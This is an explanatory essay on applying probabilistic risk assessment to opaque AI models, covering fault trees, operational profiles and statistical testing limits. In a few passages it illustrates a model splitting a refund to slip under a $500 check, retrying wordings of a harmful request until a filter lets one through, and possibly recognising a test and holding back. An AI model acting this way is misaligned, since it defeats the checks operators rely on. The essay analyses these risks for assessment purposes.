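# Can probabilistic risk assessment be applied to AI systems whose internal workings developers do not understand?

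## How probabilistic risk assessment works and what is not understood about AI models

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will cause serious harm. Analysts list the accidents that could happen, break each one into steps, give every step a probability, and combine the results into an overall risk. The method developed in work on nuclear reactors, missiles and aircraft, where the worst accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them.

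Regulators have begun to want something similar for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on developers to assess large-scale risks but largely leave the method open. PRA is an obvious candidate, but whether it can work for these models is disputed. A reactor's pumps and valves come with drawings and failure records, whereas a frontier model acquires its abilities in training, and its developers cannot fully explain how it produces its outputs.

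### Event trees and fault trees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) since the 1970s. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes risk in terms of three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick formalized this by defining a risk as a set of triplets, R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}, in which each scenario S has a likelihood L and a consequence X. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reproduces their definition. Keeping the triplets separate matters because an accident that kills one person every ten years and an accident that kills a thousand every ten thousand years have the same average toll, but few people would treat them alike.

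The first full-scope application was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a three-year project directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By then, commercial reactors of the type it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. That record was too short to show whether a melt would occur once every 1,000 reactor-years or once every 100,000, so Rasmussen's team had to build up an estimate of the frequency from smaller pieces.

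They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree follows an initiating event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. The NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, opens with the example of a broken pipe in the reactor's cooling system. Five safeguards must then work: the reactor must shut down, emergency water must cool the core, radioactivity must be removed from the containment building, heat must be removed from it, and the building must hold. Each either works or fails, which gives 2⁵ = 32 paths through the tree.

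The analysts then removed paths that made no physical sense. A later version of the tree dropped the shutdown step and split emergency cooling into an early and a late phase, which again made 32 paths. If the early phase fails, the core melts whether or not the late phase would have worked, so the tree needs no fork for the late phase. After a melt, it also needs no fork for whether the building stays intact, because a molten core will eventually breach the building. Removing such paths left 12.

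Each remaining fork needs a probability, but hardly any records existed of whole safety functions failing, so the team used fault trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as "no water reaches the core", and traces it back through logic gates to the basic failures that can cause it. An AND gate passes a failure on only if all its inputs fail, while an OR gate passes it on if any input fails. The tracing stops at basic events, such as "pump A fails". The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines a basic event as a failure that needs no further breakdown because data exist for it.

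Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that path, and adding the frequencies of all paths that end in the same harm gives the frequency of the harm. For a core melt, the result was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the nuclear establishment had expected about one in a million, and that the main contributors turned out to be small leaks, human error and shared causes of failure rather than the giant pipe break that had dominated safety planning.

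*WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history named after the study's report number, describes how an outside committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods in 1978 but found that it had understated its uncertainties. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after operators misread a small loss of coolant, much the kind of accident the study had flagged.

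### Two backup pumps

For example, suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once a decade, or 0.1 times a year, and has two backup pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Each pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The event tree starts with the initiating event, the loss of normal cooling, and has one fork for each pump. Only the path on which both pumps fail ends in harm. In the fault tree, "no cooling" sits above an AND gate whose inputs are the two pump failures.

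If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands. With one demand per decade, that is once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that 5% of pump failures come from a cause that disables both pumps at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because of the same incorrect maintenance. The sum now has two parts:

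- both pumps fail from the shared cause: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
- both pumps fail separately: (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00009

Together they make about 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000 demands, which comes to about 6 times in 100,000 years. A small impurity in the assumption of independence has multiplied the risk by six. It also changes what a third pump would buy, if the shared cause would disable that one as well:

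| Arrangement | All pumps fail, per demand | Loss of all cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, independent | 1 in 10,000 | once in 100,000 years |
| Two pumps, 5% shared cause | about 6 in 10,000 | about 6 times in 100,000 years |
| Three pumps, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | once in 10 million years |
| Three pumps, 5% shared cause | about 5 in 10,000 | about 5 times in 100,000 years |

The third pump would make the plant a hundred times safer if the pumps failed independently, but it barely reduces the risk when most of that risk comes from the shared cause, which an extra pump does not affect.

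### What the calculation takes for granted

To calculate "6 times in 100,000 years", the analyst needed to know nearly all the ways the system can fail, how often each part fails, how the parts connect, and how their failures depend on each other.

The list of possible accidents is the hardest part to be sure of. General Electric, which ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, tried to calculate the probability of a disaster there in 1953. Bartel reports that the company gave up on realistic figures after eight months, partly because its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure. Rasmussen's team conceded that it could not prove its own list complete. But a large release of radioactivity requires molten fuel, and engineers know which processes can melt fuel, so the team could organise its search around those processes. This seems to have worked quite well. Robert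 Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis committee, said some forty years later that the study had missed no important accident sequence.

Failure rates come from experience with similar parts. An analyst can start with the industry-wide failure rate for a type of pump and revise it using the plant's own record, which the NRC glossary describes as a Bayesian update.

Analysts take the structure of a fault tree from the system's drawings, and an error in that structure can distort the result more than an inaccurate failure rate. The example assumed that either pump alone can cool the core. If the core needs both, the AND gate should be an OR gate, and cooling fails about 2 times in 100 demands instead of the calculated 1 in 10,000.

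Drawings also show some of the dependence. In one of the two reactor designs that the NRC appendix covers, three emergency water systems draw on the same storage tank, so the tank appears in the fault tree of each. A loss of electric power would disable nearly everything. Other shared causes do not appear on drawings. Around 1969, American engineers argued over how often a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. General Electric put the odds below one in 400 trillion, according to Wellock. The consultant E. P. Epler, who allowed for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, thought the shutdown system would fail about once in a thousand demands. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Figures as small as General Electric's usually come from multiplying many small probabilities as though the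 failures were independent.

### Demands, profiles and two kinds of uncertainty

The "once in 100" for each pump is a probability of failure on demand: the chance that a system fails the next time something calls on it to act. For machinery this is a fairly stable property of the part. For software it depends heavily on the user. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum over all possible demands x, here in slightly simpler notation:

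probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) × F(x)

F(x) is 1 if the program fails dangerously on demand x and 0 if it does not. P(x) is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use. If a program mishandles every date before 1900, its failure probability per query is 0.2 for a genealogist who enters such a date in one query out of five, and 0.0001 for a payroll clerk who does so once in 10,000 queries. A test score therefore gives the failure probability for a particular user only if the test questions resemble that user's demands, or if someone corrects for the difference.

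The same program illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as which date the next user will type. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the assessor's lack of knowledge, such as not having noticed that old dates make the program fail. The fault itself is not random, since an unchanged program that fails on 1 March 1899 will fail on that date every time. Further study reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

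A PRA includes both kinds, which is why the NRC reports the frequency of each outcome as a distribution rather than a single number. The width of the distribution depends on the stage of the accident. Estimates of core damage have relatively small uncertainties, which the agency attributes to engineers' good understanding of the reactor's protective systems. Estimates of how much radioactivity would escape are less precise, and estimates of the resulting illness and economic loss are the least precise, because they depend on factors such as the wind.

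### What developers know about a language model

A large language model takes in text and calculates the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

Developers know a lot about this process. They wrote the architecture, so they know how many layers of calculation there are and what arithmetic each layer performs. They also know how the model is trained. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers used in that arithmetic, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the words that actually come next in its training text. Later rounds of training adjust the weights again to favour outputs that people or automatic checks score highly. Developers also have every weight, and they can run the model on any input and record each intermediate number, which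 gives them a more complete record than any engineer has of the inside of a running pump.

Developers lack an account of the computation that a model has learned. Nobody wrote the rule by which a model declines one request and fulfils another. Training produced weights that have this effect, and the architecture would be the same if the weights were different. When a model answers a chemistry question correctly, its developers can list every multiplication involved and still not know whether the answer came from a memorised passage or from something more like a derivation. Either would produce the right answer to that question, but a model that relied on memory might fail when asked about an unfamiliar compound.

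Developers also do not know which conditions change a model's behaviour. Zhao points out that a change of wording can alter it even when the task stays the same. A long conversation might also alter it, as might a cue that the model is being tested and is not in real use (researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness). Developers can test any particular input but not every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten tokens.

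An opaque model is one whose developers know its architecture and weights but do not understand the way it has learned to produce outputs. In the terms of the previous section, most of the uncertainty about how such a model will respond to a given input is epistemic. Apart from chance in the software's choice of each token, the weights and the input almost entirely determine the output. They contain the information needed to explain it, but so far researchers have recovered only parts of that information through mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour by identifying the internal features and computations that produce it).

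In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) contrast neural networks with a power grid. An analyst can draw the grid's generators, transformers and breakers, see how they connect, and combine their failure rates. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and the paper describes its decision procedures as "evolved rather than designed". Wisakanto and colleagues still think a modified form of PRA can work, with broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities.

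### The model and the system around it

People rarely use a model on its own. A product also includes the tools the model can operate, the interface, and the scaffolding, which is ordinary code that passes inputs to the model and acts on its outputs. Jackson and colleagues treat this whole system as the thing to assess. Much of it is as well understood as other software.

A shop might let a language model issue refunds but use a few lines of conventional code to reject any refund above $500. A larger refund can go out only if the model requests it and the check fails. Programmers can read the check, test it at the boundary, and look for ways around it, such as a second route to the payment system. If the check works and there is no way around it, the shop knows that no single refund can cost it more than $500, even if it doesn't know why the model requests refunds. Zhao similarly argues that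 how reliable a language model has to be as a component depends on what the whole system must achieve and on the safeguards and means of recovery around the model.

The check works because "more than $500" is easy to write down. It doesn't stop a dishonest customer, or a hundred of them, from talking the model into a $400 refund. To cover that kind of loss, the fault tree needs a probability for "model grants an improper refund". This looks like any other basic event, but the analyst had failure records for "pump A fails" and has no comparable records for the model. If the shop adds a second language model to review the first one's decisions, the tree gains another AND gate, this time with an opaque model on each side. The analyst must then estimate the share of failures that the two models have in common. That share was 5% for the pumps, but the models have no maintenance history from which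 to estimate it.

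## The view that reliability analysis requires understood components

An analyst who draws the shop's fault tree has to assign a probability to "model grants an improper refund". One school of safety engineers holds that nobody could defend any such number. Three nuclear regulators come close to this position, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which produced the first full-scope PRA. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation write that no method yet exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component.

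No single work makes the whole case for this view, but assembled from several it runs as follows:

1. A failure probability is defensible only if the analyst can list nearly all the ways the system can fail, can support a rate for those failures, and has reason to expect the rate to hold in use.
2. Support for a rate comes either from the records of separate parts or from a theory that extends test results to inputs nobody has tried.
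3. Nobody can list in advance the ways in which an open-ended model can fail.
4. A neural network has no parts with separately measurable failure rates.
5. No theory predicts what the model will do on an untried input, so the only way to find out is to run it.
6. A capable model can find new failure paths itself, so its failure rate is not a fixed property.
7. Therefore nobody can give a defensible failure probability for a frontier model.

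Given premise 1, either premise 3 or premise 6 would be enough for the conclusion. Premises 4 and 5 support the conclusion only together, because either a good theory or well-documented parts would make up for the lack of the other.

Critics can also attack the standard of proof that premises 1 and 2 set. For example, existing risk assessments already quantify the reliability of human operators. In *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) discuss a related claim, that technology nobody understands is more likely to go wrong. They note the counterargument that drug developers also seem to work by trial and error, with little understanding of how their drugs work.

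### Failures that nobody can list

Reactor analysts could limit their search for accidents to those that melted the fuel. Jackson and colleagues see no such limit for frontier models. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can broadly specify failure modes in advance, and they call that assumption "a poor fit without significant adaptation" for a language model in an open-ended setting. The same model may write code, advise a patient and operate a payment system, and some of its errors look like correct answers.

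More fundamentally, the list may be incomplete because, for many tasks, nobody has written down what an AI component should do on every input, and a system fails when it departs from what it should do. The safety consultancy Adelard explained this to the UK nuclear regulator in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). If engineers could specify the right behaviour for every input, they could probably program it without AI. So when a planning system reaches its goal by an unfamiliar route, its supervisors may be unable to tell whether it is failing.

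In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) attributes the difficulty to the number of applications a general-purpose model has. Each has its own risks, so evaluating the model's safety in general becomes intractable. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, where developers define the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf would therefore require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model. These assessments would still multiply the probability of each hazard by its severity.

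If this first argument is sound, PRA is still usable, but its low totals are unreliable. Suppose the listed scenarios add up to one serious accident in 100,000 years. If the analysts have missed a scenario that occurs once in 1,000 years, the true total is about a hundred times higher. A claim that the total is below one accident in ten years would still be true despite the same omission. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop similarly worried that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, which help in comparing safeguards but cannot show that a system is safe enough.

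The factual question is whether the varied harms a frontier model could cause can happen only through a few steps that analysts can list. A payment or a login might be such a step, as the melting of fuel is in a reactor accident.

### Parts without failure rates

Khlaaf also objects that fault trees describe the wrong kind of failure. Hardware fails at random, as when radiation upsets a circuit or a seal wears out, and engineers can estimate the mean time between failures from records of many similar parts. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and recur under the same conditions, as the fault with old dates did. In Khlaaf's example, two threads of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same moment. Statistics on random breakdowns would not reveal this fault, and only a change to the design would remove it.

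Safety standards therefore treat software differently. They set a target for the probability of failure on demand, and developers use more rigorous methods of design, checking and testing to try to meet stricter targets. Khlaaf argues that this approach does not work for trained models either, because many of the methods, such as mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, do not carry over to them. Even if they did, they would not be enough, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A frontier model therefore has neither the failure records available for a pump nor the readable design of a conventional program.

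Layers and neurons are hard to treat as the parts in a reliability analysis, because a model can err without any of them breaking. When a model approves an improper refund, every multiplication inside it has given the right product. Adelard finds it infeasible to trace how a deficiency in an AI component's inputs affects its outputs. Retraining a model to remove one error also differs from replacing a valve, because it changes the model's behaviour on every input and is likely to introduce other errors. Wisakanto and colleagues agree that calculating mean time between failures is insufficient for AI systems.

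But a fault tree does not have to model the internal workings of every component. An analyst could treat the failure of the whole AI model as one basic event, like "pump A fails". This is possible even though software faults are systematic, because the queries vary while the fault stays the same, as they did for the genealogist. Adelard considers it more practical to treat an AI component's failures as random, although they are in principle systematic.

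So the argument from parts, if sound, rules out only a PRA that breaks the model itself into components. It is sound only if researchers cannot divide a network into units whose errors they can measure separately and then combine.

### Behaviour that only a run reveals

If the assessment treats the model as a single basic event, its failure rate has to come from tests of the whole model. Robert Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that such tests reveal almost nothing without a theory of the device. Engineers test to gain confidence in a theory, which then covers the cases they did not try. For example, a steam locomotive very rarely leaves its rails, so its safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches.

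Worden then imagines a multiplier that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin and passes 120 tests. If a pocket calculator passed 120 tests, the results would support a theory of how it multiplies, and that theory would apply to every pair of integers. But each entry in the table is a separate fact, so 120 correct entries don't show whether the others are correct.

Worden considers a neural network a device of the same kind. The only theory of it is a list of billions of connection weights, and the only way to get a prediction from that list is to run the network. A small change to a prompt might therefore produce a dangerous output without warning. Further training would not help, because it only adds to what the theory must include. Adelard similarly warns that engineers cannot safely interpolate between test inputs, and *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*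 (2025) also cites the lack of a formal theory that would guarantee a network's behaviour.

Worden goes further and argues that no tractable theory of a large network could ever exist, even for a superintelligent analyst. The length of the list does not establish this. A list of the position and speed of every molecule in a gas would be just as unwieldy, yet pressure and temperature obey short laws. Unlike the table, a network often correctly answers questions that were not in its training data, so it must have picked up some regularities. Whether anyone can find them and say how far they hold is a factual question.

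Nor does the lack of a theory make tests worthless. Worden adds in a footnote that the prior probability of a correct table might be extremely small, in which case no finite number of passes would make its correctness nearly certain. This seems right about perfection, but a failure rate is a more modest thing to establish. Suppose the 120 pairs are a random sample of the pairs that users will enter:

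- A multiplier that is wrong on one pair in 10 would pass all 120 tests about three times in a million (0.9¹²⁰), so a clean run is strong evidence against it.
- A multiplier that is wrong on one pair in 1,000 would pass them all 89% of the time (0.999¹²⁰), so a clean run is hardly any evidence against it.

If the argument about theory is sound, a practical number of tests can support claims of moderate failure rates but not very low ones. If the tests do not resemble real use, they may not support even the moderate ones. Adelard similarly concludes that an AI component cannot at present match conventional software's low probability of failure on demand, but that a nuclear site might still be justified in using one where it reduces the overall risk.

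The computer scientist Stuart Russell has applied similar reasoning to safety guarantees. In a statement to the US Senate, he described trained networks as black boxes whose internal principles of operation remain a mystery. He was later one of seven reviewers who graded six AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), and commented that "none of the current activity provides any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". He added "nor does it seem possible" to provide such guarantees with giant black boxes trained on vast quantities of data, and expected the problem to get harder as the systems grow.

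Russell said only that "it's possible" that the current direction of the technology can never support the necessary guarantees, which would make that direction a dead end. His comment is about guarantees, so it doesn't rule out estimates that stop short of guaranteeing safety, such as putting a risk between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

Worden and the three nuclear regulators seek assurance from systems outside the model. Worden would put the model inside a controlling device that can veto it, and would build that device from conventional software so that engineers can have a theory of the whole system. The regulators suggest that conventional systems could keep an AI component's outputs within a safe range. An analyst can then enter a probability of 1 for the model's failure and calculate the rest of the tree as usual. As with the shop's $500 limit, this works only for harms that a simple check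 can recognise. Worden concedes that a device able to block other harms would need a model of how people and societies behave, which nobody yet knows how to build.

### A failure rate that can change

Suppose the shop tells its model to close complaints quickly, and a customer who is owed nothing demands $900. The model issues two refunds of $450. The check passes both because each is below $500, and the fault tree has no branch for a refund split in two.

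Wisakanto and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier engineered systems in a key way, because an AI system can itself discover and exploit failure modes that nobody knew about. They describe "a time-varying failure surface" instead of a failure probability built up from components, and they compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They would still adapt PRA rather than abandon it.

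Some of the change comes from developers, who fine-tune a model or replace it with a new release. Much like fitting a different make of pump, this calls for a new assessment. Adelard mostly leaves aside models that keep learning in use, because their operators would have to show that every possible change was safe.

A model with fixed weights is harder to deal with if it tries one action after another until something works. For example, if a model tries 100 wordings of a harmful request against a filter, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that used each refusal to improve the next attempt would probably need fewer attempts to reach the same probability.

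This argument is a broader challenge than the other three because it also applies to failure rates that testers measure on the model as a whole. But a tendency to search for ways around safeguards is part of how a model behaves, so tests will sample it along with everything else if the weights, tools and mix of tasks stay the same. The argument would still rule out applying a measured rate to a new version, or to a model given an extra tool or a much longer task, without fresh evidence.

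A PRA would then need frequent revision. Jackson and colleagues also discuss building the changes into the risk model, for example by including how defenders respond to an attack. This is feasible but requires many more estimates. PRA would become impossible only if new failure paths appeared faster than anyone could assess them. That depends on how often deployed models find harmful routes that tests with the same tools missed.

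## The view that failures can be counted without looking inside

A pollster can estimate how many people will vote for a candidate without knowing their reasons, provided the sample is random and comes from the people who will vote. The same reasoning underlies the statistical view of AI risk. If testers draw their trials from the operational profile, the share of trials that fail is an estimate of the failure rate in use, whatever causes the failures. The shop's analyst could then estimate the rate of "model grants an improper refund" without understanding the model's weights.

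Zhao takes this approach to language models. Nobody can calculate an opaque model's probability of failure on demand directly from the formula, because nobody knows which prompts make it fail. But if testers pick demands at random, with the frequencies of real use, each trial fails with exactly that probability, and the trials behave like tosses of a biased coin. This requires no knowledge of the system's internals, but the demands must be independent draws from one stable profile, the configuration must stay fixed, testers must reset the system between demands, and they must have an accurate way of judging each outcome, called an oracle.

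Random selection also fills much of the role that Worden gives to a theory, because it lets evaluators extend test results to untried inputs. Randomly chosen test inputs do not differ systematically from the untried ones, so their results support a claim about the overall failure rate, though not about any particular input.

Engineers had applied the idea to smaller trained networks before anyone tried it on frontier models. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues used fault trees to break a robot's safety target down into requirements for its parts. To estimate how often the robot's classifier would mislabel a random input, they combined the operational profile (how likely each input is in use) with tests of how well the classifier withstands small changes to its inputs. They tried their methods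 on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Zhao cites the paper's results to show how much the profile matters. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks the first kind of question four times out of five would get about 84% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 62%.

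Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session. An agent that works for hours with memory and tools does not meet that condition, because its early actions change its later tasks. Zhao suggests treating an agent's whole mission as one trial, but considers a full method for agents unfinished.

### Hunting for faults and estimating a rate

Most safety testing of AI models is meant to find faults rather than to measure how often they occur. Zhao compares these two purposes to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner wants to see something like ordinary driving. Testers looking for faults likewise choose difficult or suspicious inputs, so the share of those inputs that cause failures doesn't show how often users will encounter one.

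The number of faults they find doesn't show it either. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of faults in nine of the company's large software products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. So a red team (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) might report 100 new ways to make a model misbehave, and fixing them all might still prevent fewer failures than fixing one fault that a customer runs into within a week.

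A measured failure rate is much better suited to assessing the risk of accidents than of attacks, because an attacker will search for the 5,000-year fault and then use it every day. Zhao accepts that attackers who adapt to a system's defences need not follow any operational profile, and that a low average failure rate does not establish security.

Testers can combine the two purposes if they record how they chose their inputs. Suppose long conversations make up 1% of real use but half of the tests. Each failure in a long conversation counts as a fiftieth of a failure in the estimate, and each failure in a short one counts almost double. This correction, called importance sampling, requires testers to know the real frequencies and to give every kind of use some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for a kind of use that nobody tested.

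Anyone counting failures also has to say what counts as one trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Testers gave the model 328 prompts and, for four of them, judged a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and the published numbers do not give it.

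### What a clean run shows

Safety tests often end without any failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, in the sense that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

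For many products that would be good enough. But Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands. The table shows how many failures could still occur in a service with a billion requests a day after a test run with no failures.

| Trials, all passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures per day that the bound still allows |
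|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If such a service has a true failure rate of one in a million, it fails 1,000 times a day. A test of 3,000 trials would still have a 99.7% chance of finding no failures. Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure. A shop could tolerate 1,000 clumsy apologies a day, but perhaps not 1,000 disclosures of customers' private details.

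A test can also support a claim when some trials fail. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000, which may be acceptable. The bound, rather than the observed rate, should be compared with the requirement. Zhao imagines a customer-support model that is allowed to fail seriously in at most 2.5% of conversations. Its observed failure rate in tests is 1.8%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support accepting it. More trials might show whether it meets the requirement.

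### How far a clean result can move a belief

Kaur asks a slightly different question: how much should a clean result change the odds that a model is dangerous? The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. If p₁ is a worrying rate of harmful outputs and p₀ an acceptable one, the ratio for n clean trials is

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

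A likelihood ratio (Λ) of 1 would mean that the result is no evidence either way. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system fails on none of them, and the worrying failure rate is 0.001 and the acceptable rate 0.0005, then Λ = (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should then put the chance of the worrying one at about 44%.

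Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds, within a given testing budget, the evidential ceiling of the test. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result possible is a clean one, so Λ sets the ceiling on reassurance. Turned around, the formula gives the number of clean trials needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ:

n ≈ −ln τ / [p₁ × (1 − r)], where r = p₀ / p₁

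Kaur assumes that no one can run more than 100,000 trials and that the acceptable failure rate is half the worrying one. Even under a lenient standard, where a clean result only has to halve the odds of danger, the smallest worrying rate that such a test can address is 0.69 / (100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. A stricter standard requires many more trials. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. A clean result must then cut the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 trials when the worrying rate is 1 in 100 and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

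A developer could lower the floor of 1.4 in 100,000 to 1.4 in 10 million by running 10 million independent trials. Comparing the worrying rate with zero, instead of with half of itself, would also halve the number of trials needed. But either way, lowering the floor by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trials.

Kaur then applied the formulas to eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. If a model produces harmful output on 1 prompt in 100, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no harmful output below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, none of them is large enough. AdvBench would find no harmful output 59% of the time, and even the largest suite would find none 12% of the time. Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more prompts. Detecting a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5% in four tests out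 of five takes about 3,700 prompts per model, and the eight suites would detect it between 15% and 59% of the time.

These figures depend only on the number of prompts and on harm rates that Kaur assumed, so they do not rank the suites by quality. One suite checks whether a model refuses harmless requests and does not try to elicit harm. Prompts written from a shared template also provide less information than their number suggests. But the overall finding, that existing suites can provide good evidence about common failures and very little about rare ones, seems sound.

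Another remedy, besides a larger suite, is a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. Kaur extends the formula to any testing procedure by replacing the two harm rates with the procedure's chances of success against a dangerous model and against an acceptable one. For example, a team of experts might run a campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that when the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio after a failure would be 0.1 / 0.15, or two thirds. Five such failures together would be weaker evidence than one failure of the original campaign.

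So the value of a test depends on whether the attack separates dangerous models from acceptable ones, which a high success rate does little to show. To find out, testers need to run the same campaign against a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The percentages above are illustrative rather than measured, and testers would learn less from a real campaign if the model recognised the test and held back.

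Testers must also count a campaign as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on what the previous one revealed. The result is evidence about which kind of model they are testing, but the analyst needs to know how often real attackers will succeed against that model, so the result can't go directly into a fault tree.

### Ten billion hours

Aviation reached the limits of testing decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before testers saw it fail. Running ten copies at once would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would cut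 it to 114 years. A sound estimate of the failure rate would require several failures and so take even longer.

Finding and fixing faults during testing did not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which each corrected fault had made a program more reliable, and extended the trend to the required reliability. On that trend, one program would reach the required level after 23 corrections, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault.

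Much of the difficulty comes from the fact that flight software receives about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, and must get all of them right. Butler and Finelli show that the expected test time is roughly

(time to test one input × number of inputs per mission) / allowed failure probability

A system that received one input a day, and took a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. They thought this was of little use for real-time systems, which rarely receive so few inputs or run so quickly in tests.

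A chatbot is closer to the slow system. One request can count as one demand, and a developer can run as many identical copies as it has computers for, whereas Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight system. Supporting a failure rate below one in a billion takes 3 billion trials without a failure, which a service that handles a billion requests a day could run in about three days with the computing it already uses. For short text exchanges, parallel testing could therefore probably measure failure rates several orders of magnitude lower than safety suites now can.

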